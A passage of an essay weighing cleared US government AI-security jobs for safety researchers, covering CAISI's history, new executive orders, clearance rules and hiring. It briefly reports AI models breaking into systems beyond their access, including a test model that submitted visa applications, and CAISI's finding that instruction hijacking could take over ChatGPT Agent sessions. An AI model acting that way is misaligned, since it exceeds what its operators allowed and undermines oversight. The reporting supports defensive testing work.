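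*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, says that the memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights. That criticism is about surveillance and privacy more than about whether the systems work as intended. On whether they work, the memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and tells agencies to prioritise research on all four qualities. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence also had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for review. Safety specialists could help turn these requirements into tests that a system can fail. If nobody at the agencies knows how to do that, they may well settle for a supplier's assurances.

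Most of this work requires a clearance because the models run on classified networks. Horizon mentions a study by the NSA and Cyber Command of how to deploy leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. That task would suit a safety researcher particularly well.

### Helping companies guard against spies

NSPM-11 directed the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to partner with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. If a company agrees, the agencies can share threat intelligence, attack its systems in joint exercises, and help it vet staff and improve data centre security. They can also help it counter distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers.

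Someone with a background in AI safety would usually understand the technology being protected better than her colleagues, though she would know less about espionage. She could explain which files would let a thief rebuild a model, or why a company should treat the AI agents on its own network as possible insider threats. Better defences at the companies would also weaken Aschenbrenner's security argument for a government project.

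The June order adds a less secretive kind of protection, a Treasury-run clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Anthropic has said it will take part. CISA has meanwhile ordered civilian agencies to deal with the highest-risk vulnerabilities within three days. Parts of the Treasury's work are unclassified, so a specialist could start there much sooner than at the NSA.

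Funding is a problem because the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for 2027. The research service also warned that collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

### Tracking foreign AI

NSPM-11 puts the Director of National Intelligence in charge of collecting and analysing information about foreign AI that threatens the United States, including the technology, its uses and the policies of other governments. The State Department then works out what to share with allies. An amendment proposed in the House in June would go further, requiring the Pentagon's AI office to set up a cell that continuously monitors how close China and other adversaries are to AGI (House Rules Committee, 2026).

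Intelligence analysts can do a lot of good or harm. A president might start a government project out of fear that China was about to overtake American AI, and that fear would rest on what the intelligence agencies reported. An analyst who could tell a real Chinese advance from an inflated benchmark score might prevent a race based on a mistake. But if she confirmed that the advance was real, her report would help start a race.

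This function also covers models that pre-release testing misses. The administration left open models, which anyone can download, out of its framework. One lobbyist said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. The government can still study these models after their release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model. Researchers don't need secret sources to test a model they can download, but they do need a clearance to read what spies have learned about models China has not released.

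### The accord and the task force

In the autumn the White House turned to incidents in which AI models had broken into systems they were not supposed to reach. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies monitor what their models can do and how they behave, an internal team checks those controls, an independent outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee oversees everything.

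Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement, and the government isn't responsible for any of its four layers. A safety specialist who wanted to strengthen it could work for a developer or an outside auditor.

The accord did lead to some work for officials. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Carter reported that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent also belong to it. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

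The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the division of labour. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The president's science advisers will write a report on the risks, with one part on "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

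Michael's reporting system may be the best opening for a safety specialist. Somebody must decide what companies should report, and a list that covers only successful break-ins would leave out the near misses that give the earliest warning. The group's first case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, already went beyond ordinary hacking. Reporting is voluntary, although the group's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate late notification. They had apparently published no findings by early December, and the 120 days run until 12 February 2027.

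### Which work restrains AI and which speeds it up

Agencies can slow the release of a dangerous model or improve its safeguards through testing and restrictions. They also buy and deploy AI, which brings it into military and intelligence work sooner. Guarding against spies and studying foreign AI can either reduce risk or increase it. Better security makes a dangerous model harder to steal, but it also protects the lead of American companies that may be moving too fast. An alarming report about China can lead everyone to speed up.

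Choosing the right office doesn't determine what work an employee will do. The NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations and also supplies experts for the study on putting commercial models on the most secret networks. Someone hired to work on evaluations could spend most of her time on the study. Managers assign staff to whatever the president wants most, and NSPM-11 leaves little doubt that he wanted faster adoption in 2026.

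Suppose a year of restraining work is worth +1 and a year of speeding up military adoption is worth −1. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of the first and a 40 per cent chance of the second can expect +0.2. If the chances are reversed, she can expect −0.2 and would do better to stay out. These numbers are illustrative, and −1 is probably too harsh for many deployment jobs, because the military will buy the models anyway and an official who insists on proper tests may prevent an accident. The job does real damage when an official is good at removing obstacles but has no power to refuse a system that fails its tests.

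The work is harder to judge from outside because some of the rules an applicant would help carry out are classified, including an annex to NSPM-11 and the test for covered frontier models. She should ask in the interview who assigns the work and whether she could decline a project.

### How much one specialist can change

Horizon argues that one more expert can noticeably expand what an office can do, because some agencies with important roles have only a handful of full-time AI staff, if any. Horizon was recruiting for its own fellowship when it wrote this, but the staffing problem seems real. The National Cyber Director's office, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order, has a few dozen staff and had just lost some of its AI specialists. CISA was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its workforce in a year, while its duties grew. The memorandum plans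 a reserve of outside experts, which suggests that the agencies do not expect to fill the gap with permanent staff.

An office may also be small because it has little power. Companies choose whether to submit a model, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the testing programme will have gaps if major developers stay away. In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. An expert can design an excellent test and never get to use it because the company doesn't submit its model. The threat of export controls makes a refusal less likely, but a specialist in a testing office doesn't control that threat.

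It is also hard to pick the right agency in advance. Six months before Horizon wrote its guide, the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy, but by June Treasury Secretary Bessent was one of the most active officials in the field. The Commerce Department looked marginal in the two June documents and became central again within days. The biggest decision of the summer came from Commerce, which administers export controls, so someone who had joined the NSA years earlier to be near the decisions would have been outside the department that made it.

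The shutdown of Anthropic's models gives a rough idea of what staff can do. Specialists seem to have had little say in whether the government acted, but considerably more in what it accepted afterwards. The government decided to impose the ban in about a day, following a phone call between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary. Lifting it took another 18 days, during which officials met Anthropic's technical staff, the company built a new safeguard and government researchers tested it. Those researchers worked at CAISI, where some work needs no clearance.

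## What have safety-minded officials achieved, and how long did they last?

CAISI is also where the US government has most openly hired people from AI safety research, so its history is the best direct evidence of what they can achieve while companies build the models. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards.

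The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked on economic policy in Biden's White House. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led OpenAI's research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, and then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. According to his NIST staff profile, *Paul Christiano*, he was to design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security.

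Kelly left in February 2025 after a year in the job. During that time she reached voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release, as Insurance Journal reported. These agreements are the institute's most durable achievement so far. Trump revoked the Biden order on which much of the institute's work rested before she left, but the agreements survived. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said it had renegotiated both and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

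Trump's officials did change the institute's purpose. When they renamed it CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' AI systems. A researcher who had joined to study whether American models might deceive their developers would have found much less support for that work.

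An official who leaves quickly can still have a lasting effect by writing something that others must follow. Dean Ball, who is not an AI safety researcher, spent a few months in the White House in 2025 and helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan. The renegotiated testing agreements reflect that plan. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball estimated that the plan was 30 to 40 per cent complete after eleven months. He also said senior officials had departed from its spirit, most obviously when they imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice.

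### What CAISI's tests changed

The clearest example of a CAISI test changing a product is ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in it. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the AI's instructions could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that attacks found by American and British government testers had led it to restructure some of its safeguards.

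These were real improvements, and they didn't require any legal power over the companies. But they fixed particular flaws, and the companies decided what to do about them.

Fewer achievements are visible in 2026. Developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing how they and others tested it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies left out. It also has only about $15 million this year, while the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

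CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the June ban, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concluded that these evaluations hardly affected the outcome. Politico listed two cabinet secretaries, the National Cyber Director and several White House aides among the officials in the first discussions, but nobody from CAISI. Fall began technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

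Commerce Department teams led the technical talks about the jailbreak, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), but the NSA, the Treasury's chief information officer and two White House offices also took part. With so many agencies involved, it is impossible to tell how much any one expert contributed to the result.

CAISI's work on Chinese models is harder to judge because CAISI cannot expect a Chinese developer to fix what it finds. In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3, and its safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits and attack systems. Such tests are more likely to help by informing American policy. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd, a Republican, cited CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and argued that the capacity to evaluate frontier AI would become more critical. Other agencies may also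 use CAISI's methods. FedScoop reported in October, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), that Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, had worked with CAISI to build DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge chemical risks.

Outsiders can now see less of this work. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The Kimi K3 assessment still came out in July, but because of the pause, a lack of visible results since June is only weak evidence that there were no results.

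### The nuclear work

The best example of classified work making a commercial model safer comes from the Energy Department. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret setting in 2024. The testers wanted to know whether the model would reveal information that could help someone build a bomb.

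This work required security clearances. A company can itself test its model for dangerous answers about ordinary hacking, but much of what makes an answer about nuclear weapons dangerous is secret, so Anthropic's own staff could not write a complete test or reliably tell a useful answer from a wrong one.

The collaboration led to a new safeguard. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. In August 2025 the company said the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in early tests and was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

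The accuracy figure comes from artificial conversations, and real users may phrase things differently. Outsiders also cannot check how much the model could have helped a bomb-maker, because the original results are secret. Still, the project shows that cleared officials can improve a private company's model without controlling its development. But the officials mainly contributed knowledge of nuclear weapons, which an AI safety researcher would not bring. The researcher would instead design tests that a model could not easily evade and turn the experts' knowledge into something a company could use.

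### How long they stayed

Four people account for most of the public record at CAISI and its predecessor:

| Official | Background | Post | Time in government post | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Biden White House | Director | One year | Left soon after Trump took office |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center | Head of AI safety, later senior technical adviser | More than two years | Still an adviser in September 2026 |
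| Collin Burns | OpenAI, Anthropic | Director | Four days | Commerce Department chose someone else |
| Chris Fall | Energy Department, naval research | Director | Three months | Resigned |

Burns is the most discouraging case for a safety researcher. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked him to run CAISI, then replaced him within days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. Transformer says, a little more cautiously, that the White House removed him and that people attributed the decision partly to the White House's antipathy towards Anthropic.

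The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The two accounts match on the main events but differ on whether Burns had really started the job and why he lost it. The department's statement gives no reason. The press account seems more likely, because Burns had the technical background for the post and the Pentagon had blacklisted his former employer less than two months earlier, but it relies largely on unnamed sources.

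Fall, who left in July, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*), so nobody could have objected to him as an Anthropic loyalist. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*), although the department's April statement had simply called him the next director. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that, according to public reports, the White House ousted him. Whatever the reason, his departure is evidence that the post was unstable for anyone, including people with conventional government careers.

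The Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks. But in November CAISI still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). By then the administration had renamed it again, this time to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The White House had also taken more control of the staff. In October it planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials to work under the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Testers who were left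 out in June may now be able to warn decision-makers, but it will be harder for them to publish a finding that the White House dislikes.

Jobs were no more secure at CISA, the cybersecurity agency. *CISA is getting a new acting director after less than a year* reported that the agency changed acting directors in early 2026, less than a year after the previous one took charge. The agency also lost a third of its workforce, for reasons that had little to do with anyone's views on AI risk. A specialist can choose an agency with an important mission, stay out of politics and still lose her job or many of her colleagues.

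Congress could make CAISI harder to abolish by passing the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June. The act would write CAISI's current duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that this would let CAISI do much the same work "maybe a little bit better". The act would not require a president to keep a director he distrusted.

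### How a background at Anthropic became a liability

The dispute behind Burns's removal began over Anthropic's contract, which prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that new AI contracts allow "all lawful use" of the technology, but Anthropic wanted to keep both limits. Anthropic did not object to military work in general, and said Claude was then the only frontier model running on the Pentagon's classified systems.

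On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to allow unrestricted use of its technology. He threatened to compel the company to supply it under the Defense Production Act, and to declare the company a "supply chain risk". In Brookings' *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* (2026), Valerie Wirtschafter pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats the technology as essential and the second as a danger.

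Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the second option. The designation excludes the company from certain Pentagon systems and prevents contractors from using its products in their military work. The government had apparently never used this power against an American company. Anthropic sued, and by midyear the case was before the federal appeals court in Washington.

A disagreement about contract terms affected a former employee's chances at a different department, probably because officials already saw Anthropic as a political opponent. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had for months accused the company of being "woke" and of using fear to get regulations that would help it. Anthropic had also opposed efforts to stop states from regulating AI. Wirtschafter thought the White House saw the company as more concerned with risk than its competitors were and associated it with the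 Biden administration.

This matters for anyone who plans to move from a safety team into government. Anthropic is one of the main employers of safety researchers, and time there would normally be a strong qualification for a job testing frontier models. In April 2026, it seems to be why Burns lost the most senior job of that kind. Yet the government had not given up on Anthropic's technology. Mitchell notes that the NSA was reportedly using its Mythos Preview model at the time, and within weeks the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the Pentagon's designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

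The administration does not reject everyone with a background in AI safety. Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in the field, stayed through the change of president, the renaming and the departures of several directors. He and Burns had both worked at OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House than Anthropic, so Burns's connection to Anthropic is the more obvious difference between them. Another is that Burns was going to lead the office, while Christiano had a technical post that attracted less political attention.

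The liability may also fade. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the June ban on Anthropic's models, and blamed poor communication for the trouble in both. If so, better relations between a few executives and officials could remove much of the problem. And a future administration might distrust people from OpenAI. Someone who spends years at one developer before applying to the government takes a political risk that she cannot control or predict very well.

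### How much these cases prove

Only two of the four officials in the table, Christiano and Burns, came from AI safety or a frontier developer. Christiano lasted more than two years and Burns lasted four days. Two cases are too few for a useful average, though it is reasonable to think that a technical post is more secure than a directorship.

Christiano's long stay also had limits. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, explained that when he joined its board in September 2026, he had to withdraw from all model evaluations at CAISI and from everything related to OpenAI. The government had hired him to evaluate models. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November, the host describes his government role in the past tense. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says that frontier developers have a lot of power to improve safety by themselves,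 but that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

Britain is a more encouraging case. Jade Leung, who used to work at OpenAI, is chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and also advises the prime minister on AI. Like CAISI, the institute cannot order companies to do anything, but it has more money and better connections in government. This suggests that the weak results in Washington are due more to the institution than to the kind of people it hires.

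More importantly, CAISI is a poor guide to careers that require a security clearance. The Commerce Department gave it the lead on unclassified evaluations, and its directors work in public view, close to political appointees. An analyst at the NSA or a scientist at an Energy Department laboratory usually works out of public view and further from political appointees. Career civil servants also have more legal protection than political appointees, although the cuts at CISA show that this protection is limited.

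There is a little public evidence about career staff in secret agencies. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, has run its AI work under both Biden and Trump. But she rose through the agency, not through AI safety, and her publicly known work is mostly about adoption. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* reports that the strategy's new pillar uses AI directly in analysis, intelligence collection, covert action and counterintelligence. In a 2025 talk described in Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work* (2025), Raman urged agencies to move "as aggressively and assertively as possible, but also with care". Her career shows that an AI specialist can last at the CIA, but not that someone who wanted to slow a deployment would last as long or get her way.

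Secret work probably achieves somewhat more than the public record suggests, because the news covers firings but not quiet fixes. The nuclear classifier, for example, became known only because Anthropic chose to announce it. But secrecy hides failures too. If an NSA analyst warned that a model was unreliable and her managers deployed it anyway, the public would probably never find out. The missing evidence should therefore make us less certain in both directions, and it is a weak reason to expect more from a classified post than CAISI's staff have achieved in the open.

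## Which skills, clearances and contacts keep their value outside government?

A specialist who changes little inside a secret agency may still leave with career capital that is useful elsewhere. A cleared role can provide a security clearance, knowledge of how agencies make decisions, personal contacts and technical security skills. If companies keep building the most advanced AI, the value of each depends largely on whether those companies and AI safety organisations want to hire people who have it.

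Job advertisements show fairly directly what these employers want, though not whom they hire. Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead* would write policy proposals and promote joint work with agencies on testing and deploying models. The *US/NatSec Specialist* at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would manage its dealings with the administration and the intelligence and defence agencies. Palisade Research's *National Security Expert* would help security officials understand risks such as losing control of powerful AI. Security Level 5's *Senior Director, National Security* would lead partnerships to protect frontier AI infrastructure from attacks by foreign states.

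| Employer | What the advertisement asks for or stresses | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten or more years in national security, public or private; TS/SCI, active or held in the last two years | $295,000–345,000 |
| Apollo Research | At least six years' work, three of them focused on US intelligence or defence; a past clearance, Secret or higher | $150,000–240,000 |
| Palisade Research | Expertise in national security; recent experience inside an agency; no minimum number of years | $140,000–180,000 |
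| Security Level 5 | Trusted relationships across the government and security agencies | $180,000–280,000 |

These employers mostly reward more years of service than one short tour provides. Suppose a safety researcher applied for a cleared job in December 2026 and started six months to a year later. She would reach the three years in intelligence or defence that Apollo asks for in the second half of 2030, around Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system. If she needed all ten years that Anthropic asks for, she would qualify in 2037.

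The minimums are less strict than they appear. Anthropic counts private-sector work related to national security toward its minimum, and every employer except Security Level 5 invites people who don't meet every condition to apply. Employers also ask for much less experience for some posts. For *Applied AI*, a technical post serving government customers, Anthropic asks for two years of similar work and an active clearance. But that job helps agencies adopt Anthropic's models, so it would do more to speed up adoption than to improve safety.

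### The clearance

Frontier developers want staff with clearances because they now sell to security agencies and test models with them. OpenAI asks for a TS/SCI clearance for its *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, who arranges evaluations with government partners. The clearance would get its holder into the meetings, but technical colleagues will often design the tests and interpret the results, so she might have little say over what the tests measure.

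A clearance loses its value on a more definite schedule than the skills and contacts someone takes from a government job. According to the *FAQs* of DCSA, the Defense Department agency that handles background investigations, clearances have no expiry date but generally last only while the holder stays in a job that needs one. Under ODNI and OPM's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), agencies are to stop continuous vetting, the running checks on cleared staff, when a person no longer works for the government.

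Someone who leaves government loses access to classified information, but she can regain it quickly if she returns within two years. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Breaks in service* rule, the agency that takes her back must review an updated questionnaire and relevant records, but it doesn't need a new investigation unless the old one is out of date or the review raises doubts. The decision table in the Code of Federal Regulations (1998) requires a full new investigation for Top Secret or SCI access after 24 months away. The U.S. Army's *Security Clearances* says that nobody may submit a periodic reinvestigation within 12 months of leaving, so she can't renew her clearance just before she goes.

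The government plans to relax these limits under a new scheme, described in *New Vetting Scenarios Designed to Speed Up On-Boarding* from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. The scheme depends on a computer system that officials expected to be ready by the 2027 fiscal year.

| Time since leaving | Current rule for TS/SCI | Planned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | Updated questionnaire and records check | New questionnaire and fingerprints |
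| 2 to 3 years | Full new investigation | New questionnaire and fingerprints |
| 3 to 5 years | Full new investigation | New questionnaire and selected checks |

In July 2026 the two-year limit still generally applied, although a study required by Congress had raised the idea of a five-year window for veterans (Kyzer, 2026, *Could Veterans Soon Have Five Years to Return to Cleared Work*). Kyzer would go further and let people keep their eligibility while they work outside cleared jobs. That would help safety researchers more than a longer window would, because they could work at a nonprofit for many years and still be available in a crisis.

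For now, someone who left at the end of 2028 could return quickly until the end of 2030. She would also stop meeting Anthropic's clearance condition then, but Apollo accepts a clearance held at any time in the past. A lapse does not count against her, because records distinguish an ordinary departure from a finding that someone is unfit to hold a clearance, as *Does Your Security Clearance Expire When You Leave the Military?* explains.

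She could also get a clearance without ever working for the government. She can't apply for one herself, but DCSA allows a company that does classified work to sponsor an employee whose job requires access. The company can start the process before she joins, once she has accepted a written offer. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that obtains clearances for the company's own staff. Many of OpenAI's advertisements ask for people who already have a clearance, probably because a new TS/SCI clearance can take more than a year. The company might still agree to wait for a researcher it wanted for her technical work.

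### What a clearance adds to pay

Workers with higher clearances earn more on average. ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026) put average total pay in 2025 at $107,439 for people with a Defense Department Secret clearance and $139,261, or 30 per cent more, for those with TS/SCI. People with clearances from intelligence agencies such as the CIA and NSA averaged $165,063.

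These figures are weak evidence of what the clearance itself is worth. The survey has no comparison group of similar workers without clearances, and half its respondents had at least ten years' experience. Pay rises steeply with seniority, from an average of $73,213 for new entrants to $132,805 for senior staff. Among people whose pay had risen, only 3 per cent gave a higher clearance as the main reason, while 38 per cent gave their own performance. *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth* (2026) points out that federal wage data do not isolate a clearance premium, so there is no official figure to check the survey against.

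Frontier developers pay far more than these averages. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Security Engineer* (2026) offers $293,000 to $385,000 plus equity and requires an active clearance and at least five years of security engineering. Since TS/SCI holders average less than half the bottom of that range, most of the pay probably reflects engineering skill and working at a rich AI company. A safety researcher who already has a job at a frontier developer would be unlikely to gain financially by leaving to get a clearance.

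### Knowledge of how agencies decide

Safety organisations want people who can tell them which office will make a decision and what would persuade its officials. Apollo asks for a "robust and up to date understanding" of decision-making in the intelligence and defence agencies, Congress and the executive branch. Palisade wants someone who could explain how the president's daily intelligence brief gets written and why it matters.

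Some of this knowledge goes out of date quickly. Palisade's head of policy, Dave Kasten, worked in national security contracting and held a clearance for a while, but Palisade is hiring because he lacks recent experience "inside the building". Someone who left government in early 2025, when the Treasury had almost no role in AI policy, would have known an AI Safety Institute that has since changed its name twice and lost much of its independence. She would still know how officials clear a memo, fight over a budget or delay an order they dislike. Those habits change slowly, so that knowledge might stay useful for a decade.

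People can learn much of how government offices work without a clearance. 80,000 Hours observes that anyone can look up an office's formal powers, but its informal influence is harder to learn. To learn it, 80,000 Hours suggests jobs with broad exposure, such as congressional staff posts or temporary assignments to an agency. A strong performer in Congress can rise from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, about as long as it would take to get a TS/SCI clearance and finish a short tour.

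A cleared job teaches things that a job in Congress can't. An analyst learns which intelligence reports senior officials read, how they treat a warning with low confidence and when they ignore one. Palisade and Apollo would find that useful, because they are trying to persuade those officials to take seriously a harm that has not yet happened. The knowledge is much less useful if the analyst's next employer deals mainly with Congress or the states.

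### Contacts and the rules on using them

Contacts inside classified offices are harder to replace. A think-tank researcher can meet congressional aides and White House staff at public events, but she will rarely get to know an NSA evaluator that way. All three safety organisations stress relationships. Palisade also asks for exceptional judgement about when to use trusted relationships and when to leave them alone, because former colleagues would soon stop answering an analyst who called them every time her new employer published a paper.

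How long contacts last depends partly on who wins elections. 80,000 Hours notes that career civil servants stay when a new president takes office, while political appointees usually leave when their party loses the White House. A researcher whose best contacts are Trump's appointees could lose most of her access in January 2029. She might regain some of it later, because new administrations often recruit from think tanks that share their politics. Contacts among career staff are safer, although cuts like those at CISA can remove them too.

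The law also limits how former employees can use their contacts. Under the federal conflict-of-interest statute, a former employee may never lobby the government on another party's behalf over a specific matter, such as a contract, that she worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials must wait at least a year before they lobby their old department on any matter. An evaluator who had helped negotiate a testing agreement with Anthropic could join the company, but she couldn't argue with the government on its behalf about that agreement. She could still advise her new colleagues privately, and she could argue for a general policy that affected every developer, unless she had been a senior official.

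Former intelligence staff face further limits on working for foreign governments. The U.S. Code restricts the later jobs of people who held certain intelligence posts, and violations carry criminal penalties and can affect their clearances. Agencies must notify them of the restrictions in writing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs* describes an earlier rule that required intelligence employees with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) to report any job with a foreign government for up to two years after they left.

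These limits matter for AI safety because one of the best public employers in the field, the UK's AI Security Institute, is part of the British government. An analyst who might later want to work there should find out before joining the NSA whether her post would restrict the move. Moving to a private organisation with a London office, such as Apollo, should be simpler.

### Who has made the move

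The best-known people to go from government to AI companies had much more to offer than a short stint in a job requiring a security clearance. Paul Nakasone, a general who ran the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. Dean Ball joined OpenAI in 2026 after helping write the president's AI plan. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, had once led OpenAI's alignment research.

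Kasten at Palisade is closer to an ordinary case. His background shows that a safety organisation will give a senior policy job to someone who once held a clearance but has no recent experience inside government, though not how much the clearance helped him get the job.

These few cases are a poor sample, because moves by junior staff rarely make the news. An analyst who spent three years at the NSA and then joined a developer's security team would probably attract no attention. Still, none of the known cases suggests that a junior researcher can turn two years in an agency into real influence at a frontier developer.

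### Technical security skill

Hands-on security skills have the widest market. Someone with them could protect a developer's model weights, test a nonprofit's defences or work for a bank, and no official has to approve the move. But AI companies want extensive experience. For its *Applied AI Engineer Cyber Government* role, OpenAI asks for seven years of technical experience, TS/SCI and a current full-scope polygraph, which only some intelligence jobs require. Apollo Research asks for five years in hands-on security roles and direct experience of attacking systems for its *AI Security Researcher* role.

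An AI safety background is a weak substitute for security experience. Apollo Research's *Security Engineer* job advert doesn't require one, because Apollo would rather teach AI safety to a security practitioner than security to a safety researcher. A researcher who spends her time in government writing policy or managing evaluations won't gain the security experience that even this safety organisation prefers. She would have to take an operational job to get it, and her research skills might fade while she learned the work.

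Computer security skills have no official expiry date, but their details age as attackers and tools change. AI may speed that up, since commercial models can already find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Judgement about what a hostile state would try next should last longer than skill at finding ordinary bugs. An agency such as the NSA is probably the best place to learn that judgement, which frontier developers need to protect their models from foreign spies. A private company's security team would teach someone as much about general security engineering, without the wait for a clearance.

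### Is it better to build broad experience first?

80,000 Hours advised in November 2025 that people early in their policy careers build contacts, institutional knowledge and credibility before they specialise in AI. Its example is a congressional intern who mostly answers phones but learns how Congress works, and so may advance faster than someone in a narrower AI job. It suggests that applicants judge a job by the people they would meet, what they would learn, the skills they would practise and the strength of the credential.

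A cleared job provides a useful credential but a narrower range of contacts. An intelligence analyst works closely with colleagues in her own agency and has fewer chances to meet congressional staff, journalists or people at AI companies. The guide recommends a broad network because nobody can tell in advance which relationships will matter. This is even harder to predict if frontier AI development stays private, since the important decision might come from the Commerce Department one month and a company's board the next.

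The guide also warns that some roles close off others. Congressional staff almost always have to pick a party and rarely switch, and even a campaign donation or membership in a partisan student group can count against someone in a heavily vetted job. Career agency posts have an advantage because civil service jobs are formally nonpartisan, but some analysts think the Trump administration has weakened that advantage by bringing political vetting into career hiring. Collin Burns's removal from CAISI suggests that a former employer can now count against a candidate much as party affiliation does.

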